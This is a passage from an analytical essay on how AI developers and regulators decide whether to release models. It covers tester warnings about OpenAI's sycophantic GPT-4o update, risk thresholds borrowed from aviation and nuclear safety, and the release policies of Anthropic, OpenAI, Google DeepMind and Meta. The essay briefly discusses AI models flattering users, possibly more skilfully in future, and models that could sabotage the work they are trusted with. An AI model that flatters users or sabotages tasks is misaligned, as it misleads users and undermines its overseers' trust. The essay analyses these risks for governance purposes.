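The episode shows that a large set of good measurements can miss a serious fault that some experienced people have sensed. More measurements of the same kind would not have helped, because users' approval was part of the problem. The case is evidence against the view that a release committee should ignore impressions it can't quantify.

OpenAI's case doesn't prove that testers are generally right. People know about the testers' warning because the launch went badly and OpenAI wrote about it. If testers had felt uneasy about ten earlier updates that turned out well, the company would have had no reason to publish that. Lambert quotes the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". Checking that claim would require a count of how often each was right, and no AI developer has published one.

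In an invented example, five out of 100 updates have a serious fault. Testers object to four of those five, but also to 19 of the 95 sound ones, so they are right in four of their 23 objections, or about one in six. If they had objected to only five of the sound updates, they would have been right in four out of nine. A manager who hears that a model feels off therefore needs to know how often the testers object to sound updates.

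Even the worse record could justify a delay. Acting on every objection would mean holding back 19 sound updates to stop four bad ones. That is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than about five times as much harm as a needless delay. A new chatbot personality can usually wait a week with little harm. The same objection to a model that helps doctors diagnose patients would need more support, because the delay might harm patients.

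OpenAI also described its choice as launching or withholding the model, but it could have postponed the launch for a few days to investigate. A vague warning from testers can be a very good reason to do that, even though it is poor evidence that a model is harmful. OpenAI could have asked the testers what bothered them, collected the answers they disliked, and shown those answers to people who hadn't written the questions.

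Developers could learn how reliable their testers are by having them record a verdict on every candidate before they see its scores, then comparing the verdicts with what happens after release. This would take time, since OpenAI, for example, had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Developers also couldn't find out whether an objection was correct if the update was never released.

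### Would a better metric have been enough?

Defenders of measurement can reply that OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy. The rival developer Anthropic had built one in 2022, and OpenAI was researching related problems, but neither was part of OpenAI's release process. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations, and in August 2025 it reported that sycophantic answers on its tests had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. Those tests would probably catch the April update today, without anyone having to rely on intuition.

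This is a good reply about this fault but a less convincing one about the next, since somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can write a test for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models already handled badly. The tests are therefore useful for checking whether a known weakness has improved. But OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so an analyst couldn't use them as the probability of harm in a net benefit calculation.

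New tests also have gaps of their own. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A test that scores one answer at a time would not detect this failure. A model trained to do well on a sycophancy test may also learn to flatter in ways the test doesn't cover. Georgetown Law reports that experts worry that the April update was an obvious case and that later models could flatter more skilfully.

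The better metrics also depend on human judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports a 65% to 80% drop in answers that fell short of what it wanted. Clinicians helped define a good answer and graded the results. They agreed with one another about 71% to 77% of the time, so even a precise-looking score reflects some of the disagreement that divides ethics boards.

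Measuring a model's risks doesn't settle what to do about them, either. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but it restored the model after users protested and kept it available for six months, even though it had the model's sycophancy score and a safer alternative. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) notes that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it on 13 February 2026. The official reason was falling use. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had said in meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

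Older research on prediction suggests a way to use both expert judgement and measurements. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer distinguished between collecting information and combining it, and found that the best predictions came from a formula that used both human observations and test scores. For a chatbot, six testers could each talk to a candidate version and rate it from 1 to 5 on fixed questions, such as whether they would want a distressed friend to use it. If two testers gave it a 1, the developer would delay the launch while other people read the conversations.

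The ratings would need to be that specific because Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse against formulas when the evidence included interviews, and an unstructured chat with a model is a kind of interview. Even then, such a rule would have stopped the April update only if the testers had been willing to rate their unease numerically and the company had agreed beforehand that two low ratings were enough.

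## Setting limits on risk in advance

A rule that delays a launch after two low ratings works only if the company agrees to it before anyone sees the ratings. Safety regulators likewise set in advance a level of risk that they will not accept, whatever the benefit, and compare costs with benefits only below that level.

### Three zones

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three zones. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives guideline figures for the boundaries between them.

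| Zone | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, if good controls are in place |

HSE sets an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, and a stricter limit for people on whom somebody else imposes a risk "in the wider interest of society".

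The invented medical model saves 500 lives a year and causes 50 deaths. If the deaths fall at random on a country of 10 million people, each person's yearly risk is 5 in a million, which is in the middle zone, where a regulator can take the benefits into account. If criminals use the model only against a minority group of 100,000 people, each member's yearly risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the upper limit. A regulator applying HSE's figures would then refuse the model, although it would save a net 450 lives a year, and would not have to decide how much extra weight the minority's deaths deserve.

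HSE would allow an activity in the top zone for "exceptional reasons", and it describes the figures as guidelines to apply with common sense. It also admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in farming and forestry, which were among the most dangerous British industries in 1999–2000, only about 1 worker in 13,000 was killed. Most decisions are therefore about the middle zone.

### Gross disproportion

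The test of whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could leave the risk alone only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two.

This still compares costs and benefits, but is deliberately weighted towards safety. Suppose a filter would cost an AI developer $5 million a year and prevent harm worth $2 million. An ordinary cost–benefit analysis would reject it, because the cost is 2.5 times the benefit. HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. On those figures, the developer could leave out the filter if the risk to the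 public was low, but would have to install it if the risk was high.

HSE does not accept a cost–benefit analysis as the only argument for leaving out a safeguard, and operators may not use one to justify falling below established good practice. AI developers have fewer established practices to follow, so they would have to rely more on the calculation.

Critics, especially in the nuclear industry, object to the vagueness of "gross" and "reasonable". The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a court judgment that called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. A government taskforce proposed replacing the test with plain proportionality. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also urged the government to set the national standard for tolerable risk itself, instead of leaving this to individual regulators. Ministers replied in March 2026 that they would define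 "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and ask an expert panel to report by June, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

The United States may go further. Its nuclear regulator has proposed dropping a 50-year-old rule that companies must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes the radiation physicist Emily Caffrey, who calls the rule "a fair idea" but thinks that in practice it forced companies to take ever stricter precautions. In both countries the main dispute is over how much an operator must do once it has met the limit, and an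 AI regulator that copied the British rule would face the same dispute.

### One in a billion

The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aviation regulators reached that number by working backwards from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic faults, and gave each an equal share:

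$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The 100 was a guess, but the accident rate was not. An AI regulator would have to guess both.

Limits on individual risk also work badly for a product that reaches everybody. Britain has almost 70 million people, so a model that gave each of them a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death would kill about 70 a year and still count as broadly acceptable. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, it would kill nearly 7,000. HSE therefore has a separate limit for disasters. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

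Dutch nuclear rules set stricter limits on larger accidents. They allow an accident that kills 10 people at most once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 at most once in 10 million years, and one that kills 1,000 at most once in a billion years. Each step multiplies the deaths by 10 but divides the permitted frequency by 100, so the expected deaths per year fall to a tenth. A regulator can use limits like these to express the view that one disaster with 1,000 victims is worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

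### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for similar limits on advanced AI. A risk threshold might forbid a model that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack killing over 1,000 people. A capability threshold might instead require safeguards once a model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. Testers can observe the student's progress but not the chance of an attack. However, the model's ability is only an indirect measure of the danger, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

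Risk thresholds have several advantages in their account. A regulator can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same limit on expected deaths, whereas two capability thresholds may allow very different amounts of danger without anyone noticing. The developer can use the cheapest safeguard it finds that works. And a company that has to set an acceptable level of risk in advance cannot decide, once its model is finished, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

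The company can still skew the estimate. Boeing rated a faulty activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or that companies give each step of a scenario to a different assessor, which would make it harder for anyone to skew the overall estimate.

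Their larger worry is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding on a release. Suppose the limit is the 1 in 100,000 a year above, and 200 people a year would attempt an attack with the model's help. The model reaches the limit when it raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 20 million:

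$$200 \times \frac{1}{20{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Experts then judge which test results would indicate that much help, and those results become the capability threshold. A model that crosses it needs safeguards. If filters stopped nine attempts in ten, the model could give ten times as much help in the remaining attempts and stay within the limit.

No test can detect a change of 1 in 20 million, so the experts would be guessing at that step. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might leave a capability threshold where it is, even though it seems too loose given the estimates, because the company doubts the estimates or because the ability is very useful. That is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that a limit is supposed to remove. Koessler and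 colleagues would give risk thresholds more weight as the estimates improve.

### Where the limit comes from

When regulators refuse to consider benefits above a risk limit, Koessler and colleagues point out, they are describing how to apply a limit that has already been set. Whoever sets the limit should always take benefits into account, and allow more risk where the benefits are greater.

Regulators have mostly considered benefits when setting limits on risk, if sometimes indirectly. American nuclear officials compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work poorly for AI, since a company's revenue may not include the value of a scientific discovery. Britain's Health and Safety Executive took its limit for disasters from Canvey Island,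 an industrial area on the Thames whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Many regulators copied a figure from another industry. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly chance varies between industries and countries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Costs also affect the limit. HSE generally advises against building new homes near a chemical plant if residents would face a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million, which is a tenth of its upper limit for the public. It explains that refusing permission for new homes costs much less than making an existing site safer. The same argument would support a stricter limit for an unreleased AI model than for one that hospitals already depend on.

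A regulator that sets a risk limit in advance weighs benefits and harms earlier, much as lawmakers did for the AI Act's bans. At that point, the regulator can consult the public and does not yet know which company will gain.

A fixed limit handles unusual cases badly. Suppose a regulator expects medical models to save about 1,000 lives a year and allows each to cause at most 20 expected deaths a year. It would then have to refuse a model expected to save 100,000 lives and cause 21 deaths. A defender of limits can answer that the regulator should raise the limit openly, for every developer. This is a good answer if the limit is raised once a decade. But if the regulator raised it whenever a valuable product arrived, it would be weighing benefits against harms case by case, which the limit was meant to prevent.

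### The EU's code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies some of these ideas to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

A company that signs must set acceptance criteria for each serious risk it identifies. For the main risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, these criteria are tiers of model ability. Testers must be able to measure the tiers, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do now. The company must explain why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess, or restrict or withhold the model.

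The code also requires a safety margin. For example, if a dangerous tier begins at a score of 80% on some test, a developer might act at 60%. Developers may express their risk estimates in words or numbers.

Each company proposes its own tiers, margin and form of estimate under the code, so one could declare "moderate" risk acceptable and then find that its model poses moderate risk. The Commission can challenge the company's reasoning, but the code gives it no official figure, like the FAA's one in a billion, to compare it with. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some companies already treat a threshold as a point at which to stop and others as a trigger for more safeguards, which makes their decisions hard for outsiders to compare.

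### Adding risks together

A system can meet every limit and still be too dangerous. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten kinds of disaster, and a system just meets all ten limits. If the disasters are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 1 in 1,000. Separate limits also give developers a reason to divide risks finely, because a developer that split cyberattacks into five categories would get five allowances.

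For rocket launches, the FAA used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each at 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2016 it replaced them with a single combined limit of 100 per million. The total hardly changed, but a company whose rocket released no toxic gas could now accept more risk from debris. A combined limit stops a company from gaining by splitting risks into more categories, but it also lets a low risk in one category offset a high risk in another.

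AI risks may not be independent, either. One trick that defeats all of a model's filters could make all ten disasters possible at once. In the extreme case, they would only ever happen together. The yearly chance of any disaster would then be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, but all ten would happen at once. The expected number of disasters is the same either way, but a regulator that thinks like the Dutch one would consider ten simultaneous disasters much worse.

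Risks are hard to add up even when every harm is a death. HSE found no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an old person, or death from cancer with death from a less dreaded cause. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI risks are even harder to combine because the harms are of different kinds. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

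Exceeding any one limit should be enough to block a release. Otherwise a developer could offset an intolerable risk of biological attack with an excellent record on privacy, and the limit would be just another factor to weigh. But this rules out only the release as proposed. If the unacceptable risk comes from letting the model run programs unsupervised, the developer can release it without that ability.

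A regulator could therefore require each risk to stay within its own limit, and all the risks measured in deaths to stay within a combined limit as well. Reviewers would still have to use judgement for harms without a shared unit, though they could reasonably be more suspicious of a model close to the limit on eight risks than of one close to the limit on a single risk.

### What twelve companies have written down

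SaferAI, the non-profit behind the cybercrime estimates, has checked what limits AI companies set for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, drawn mostly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The second column of scores covers how a company sets its limits and determines whether it has met them.

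| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, with 75% on risk governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. Companies can therefore learn much more from one another about who should oversee safety than about how to set a limit on risk.

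Nine of the twelve companies scored below 10% for stating how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Some companies put numbers on severity. xAI, for instance, refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. But no company states what probability of such a disaster it would accept, so none has a full risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense. A limit based only on the number of deaths doesn't distinguish a model with a 1-in-10 chance of causing 100 deaths from one with a 1-in-10-million chance. No company sets a number for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

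Companies' promises to stop are also weaker than they first appear. METR counted nine companies with written conditions for halting a deployment. But when Stelling and colleagues graded how firmly companies commit to halting development if safeguards fall short, no company scored above 50%. xAI's policy, for example, is that it "may temporarily" shut down a system.

The overall ranking deserves some caution. The scores are based on written policies, so a careful company with a short policy scores badly, and a company can earn points for a clear limit that is far too loose. SaferAI helped G42 write the policy that came third, and the criteria follow a framework that SaferAI's researchers helped to develop. AI Lab Watch rated Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, while SaferAI gave them almost the same score. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. The finding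 about missing probabilities is firmer, because anyone can check the policies for them.

A company can decide how much risk to accept before anyone can estimate the risk. Companies could object that a number would be false precision, but it would record a choice rather than an estimate. If a company's policy set a limit of "no more than 1 in 100,000 a year", the company could not yet prove that its model met the limit, but outsiders would notice if the next version of the policy said 1 in 10,000.

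## How frontier AI developers decide on a release

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, set no acceptable probability of disaster, so someone at each company has to judge whether a model's residual risk is acceptable. The companies' policies mostly cover what evidence that person sees and who else must agree. Anthropic asks its executives to compare the risk with the benefits, while OpenAI asks its executives whether the risk is within acceptable levels.

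### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff rate the residual risk from models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, or that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. They also rate the residual risk from models that could sabotage the work they are trusted with or automate research. They then give an overall rating and a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether, and if so why, the benefits justify the risks.

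The policy contains no formula for this comparison and no level of risk that would rule out a release whatever the benefit. It describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each level of model ability. For known biological weapons, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard, but it treats the full set as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow all of them if other developers don't.

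Specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and elect a majority of its board. Neither body normally has to approve the report, but both must do so if "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose, plays a major role in the decision.

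Requiring more signatures here is sensible, because any developer can make that argument. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would need permission, also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so helps to decide whether permission is needed. Staff provide some check, because at least 200 employees see the full report and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy.

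Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to request a review at any time. They had not requested one for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on it.

When Anthropic releases a model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A series of small improvements could therefore reach the public under an old risk-benefit determination until the next report covers them.

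### How Anthropic argued the benefits

Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, from February 2026, concludes that the company's development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The report rates the risks in words and lists the benefits, without giving a total for either. The listed benefits include giving extra support to scientists and charities, developing safety practices that are practical for other companies to copy, and informing governments about what AI can do.

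The list's few numbers include discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profit organisations and a count of more than 10,000 scientists who had used Anthropic's connections to scientific databases and similar tools in the previous 28 days. Nobody converts these figures into lives, money or any other unit that could be compared with a risk. According to a footnote, staff sometimes make rough estimates of expected damages, but use them to choose which threats to study.

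Most of the listed benefits come from Anthropic's position as a leading AI company. Releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in the report, contributes to them indirectly by keeping the company competitive. The list doesn't show how much anyone would lose if Anthropic withheld that model for three months, which Anthropic would need to know to decide whether to release it. The same list could support almost any release that helped Anthropic keep up with its rivals.

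Anthropic says it kept the discussion of benefits brief because it considers the risks low, and that it may need to say more about benefits if the risks rise. That is reasonable if the risks are low, since a modest benefit would then outweigh them. The determination therefore depends almost entirely on the risk ratings.

METR reviewed one of those ratings, with access to some unpublished material. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace Anthropic's entry-level researchers. The model scored close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, as many as 17% of its researchers could have disagreed. METR concluded that Anthropic had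 not adequately supported its rating. The risk may still have been very low, but the risk side of the risk-benefit determination had weaker support than that rating suggests.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, describes how Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of sabotage from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its filters that nobody had noticed for eleven months. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. These ratings show that the risks have grown but not whether they have doubled or risen a hundredfold, so it is impossible to say how much the benefits would have to grow to match.

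Anthropic publishes more figures in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which counts more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people found with Claude. It also reports that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its update on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. To use these figures in a net benefit calculation, an analyst would still have to estimate how many attacks or infections the work prevented, and how much of that work people could have done with another company's model.

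### OpenAI's tiers and holistic judgement

OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how it complies with California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. Under the framework, a harm is severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. OpenAI also estimates the probability of some severe harms, but the framework sets no maximum probability.

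OpenAI sorts models into tiers by ability. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model gives help that people could mostly find in public sources. A Tier 2 model lets a small group do much more than it could alone, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has similar tiers for weapons and loss of control. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing beforehand.

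Testers begin with automated evaluations. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores may indicate a new tier, and if a model reaches one, experts can try to confirm the result by hand. OpenAI then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Reviewers might, for example, discount a high score if the test was badly designed.

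Despite its broad name, the holistic judgement covers only what the model can do, not whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Staff next consider the risk that remains after safeguards, with a safety margin, and OpenAI will not deploy the model if that risk exceeds acceptable levels. As written, this test takes no account of benefits, even a cure for a disease. In practice, because "acceptable" has no numerical definition, an executive who thinks a model is valuable may be more willing to call its risk acceptable. Anthropic's executives can do the same, but they at least have to write down the benefits they are relying on.

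OpenAI has treated models as crossing a risk threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026 it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This rule is useful in doubtful cases because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. But it works only for dangers that have a threshold, and OpenAI had none for the flattery that made the April 2025 version of GPT-4o harmful.

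OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older policy, still determines who approves a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, whether it is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. The committee can use this power only if it learns of a problem in time.

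### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level". Staff must argue that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must accept the argument before Google releases the model. The framework also calls for this review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

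Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team approves releases after reviewers from several disciplines have assessed the residual risk. Meta promises not to release a model it rates "high" risk until safeguards bring the rating down to "moderate", and to stop developing one it rates "critical". A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. A model does not meet this test if a rival's model would enable the same attack.

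| Developer | Test for a release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust |
| OpenAI | Residual risk is within acceptable levels | Company leadership; a board committee can halt the release |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case is good enough | A corporate governance body |
| Meta | Residual risk is no more than moderate | A leadership team |

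### When every developer's addition is small

Meta's definition makes marginal risk part of the threshold. Judging releases by their marginal risk can fail when successive releases each add a little risk until the total is large, or when all the models are equally dangerous and come out together.

Suppose five developers each offer a model that could help terrorists plan an attack. Any one of the models would raise the yearly chance of an attack by 2 percentage points, and the other four would add nothing more, because terrorists need only one. Each developer compares the risk from all five models with the risk from the other four:

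$$\text{marginal risk} = 2 - 2 = 0$$

The five models together have added 2 points that no one's assessment includes, even though each developer is right that withdrawing its own model would change nothing.

An analyst could divide the total among the five developers using Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method, which averages what each model adds across every possible order of release. Each model comes first in one fifth of the orders and adds 2 points only then, so each developer is responsible for 0.4 points. This divides responsibility more fairly than assigning each developer zero, but a single developer would still achieve nothing by holding back.

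The first developer to release its model can't use the same excuse, because its marginal risk at that moment is the full 2 points. It may argue that a rival would release a similar model three months later anyway, so its own release only brings the danger forward by those three months and adds half a point. If the rival expects this and hurries, both models come out sooner than either company wanted.

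OpenAI wrote an exception of this kind into its policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Under the policy, OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The announcement would help outsiders see what was happening. The check on overall risk would be less useful, since all four latecomers in the example would pass it.

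Anthropic promises a fuller explanation. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal reasoning, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and trust would then see the full 2 points before deciding on a release that accounts for almost none of them. They might still approve it, for the same reason as the executives.

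### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, citing a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody gains by doing so alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

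Whether this is right depends on what rivals and governments would do. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if every developer continues and 3% if they all stop. The careful company should continue, and campaign for a joint halt, if stopping alone would raise the chance to 11% because the world would lose its research. It should stop if stopping alone would lower the chance to 9%, because the race would slow down or governments would act. Anthropic gives no such estimate in its policy, and concedes there that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

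In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the positive side of the argument, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. GovAI provides some outside evidence of this kind of influence, noting that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. But rivals can copy a weaker promise as easily as a strong one, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what other companies do.

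Amodei also admits that a leading company accelerates the whole field. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If that pace pushes rivals to hurry, it belongs on the same side of the calculation as the danger of leaving the field to them. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026).

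Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make the collective-action argument, and most companies probably think this. A careless developer with that belief would reach the same conclusion as a careful one. Outsiders therefore need some way to check whether a developer is in fact more careful, which is one reason the quality of the Risk Reports matters.

Anthropic promises to delay in two circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. These promises answer much of the objection that Anthropic uses its rivals as an excuse. But Amodei says that American AI companies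 are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a secure lead will be hard to find. The second promise also doesn't apply if even one relevant competitor can't make a strong argument that its risks are contained.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but did not offer it to the public, saying the model was too good at breaking into widely used software. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first. In June Anthropic said it would extend the programme to about 150 more organisations, shortly before the American government imposed restrictions of its own.

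The case for this decision doesn't depend on an exact estimate of benefits or harms. A model that can find software flaws is useful both to the company that wrote the software and to anyone who wants to attack it. A public release would give both groups the model on the same day, but repairing software takes time. A restricted release gives defenders a head start, but it makes other customers wait. It also leaves out some defenders, such as a small hospital that maintains its own software, and they may be the least able to protect themselves when similar models become common.

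Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. Futurism wrote that the company had "made a show" of withholding Mythos, and linked the decision to 2022, when Anthropic held back a chatbot and let OpenAI win the acclaim with ChatGPT. A company can gain publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell even when the danger is real, and the serious flaws that people have since found using Claude suggest it was. Nobody can say how many attacks the restriction prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the model.

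Anthropic's policy sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so no threshold required its best-known refusal to release a model. Executives made that decision themselves, which is a reason to leave them some discretion. The policy also would not have stopped them from releasing the model.

People also cite the Mythos decision when debating whether one company should pause alone. A participant in the forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that Mythos showed one company could send a strong signal and change politics, so holding back can achieve something. Another replies that Anthropic had specific concerns about Mythos that anyone could understand, and that a pause over vague fears, followed by a restart without much progress, might not persuade anyone. Both arguments are plausible, and a single case can't show how rivals would respond to a general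 halt. Withholding one model for a while is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its place at the frontier.

### A joint board and an automatic reviewer

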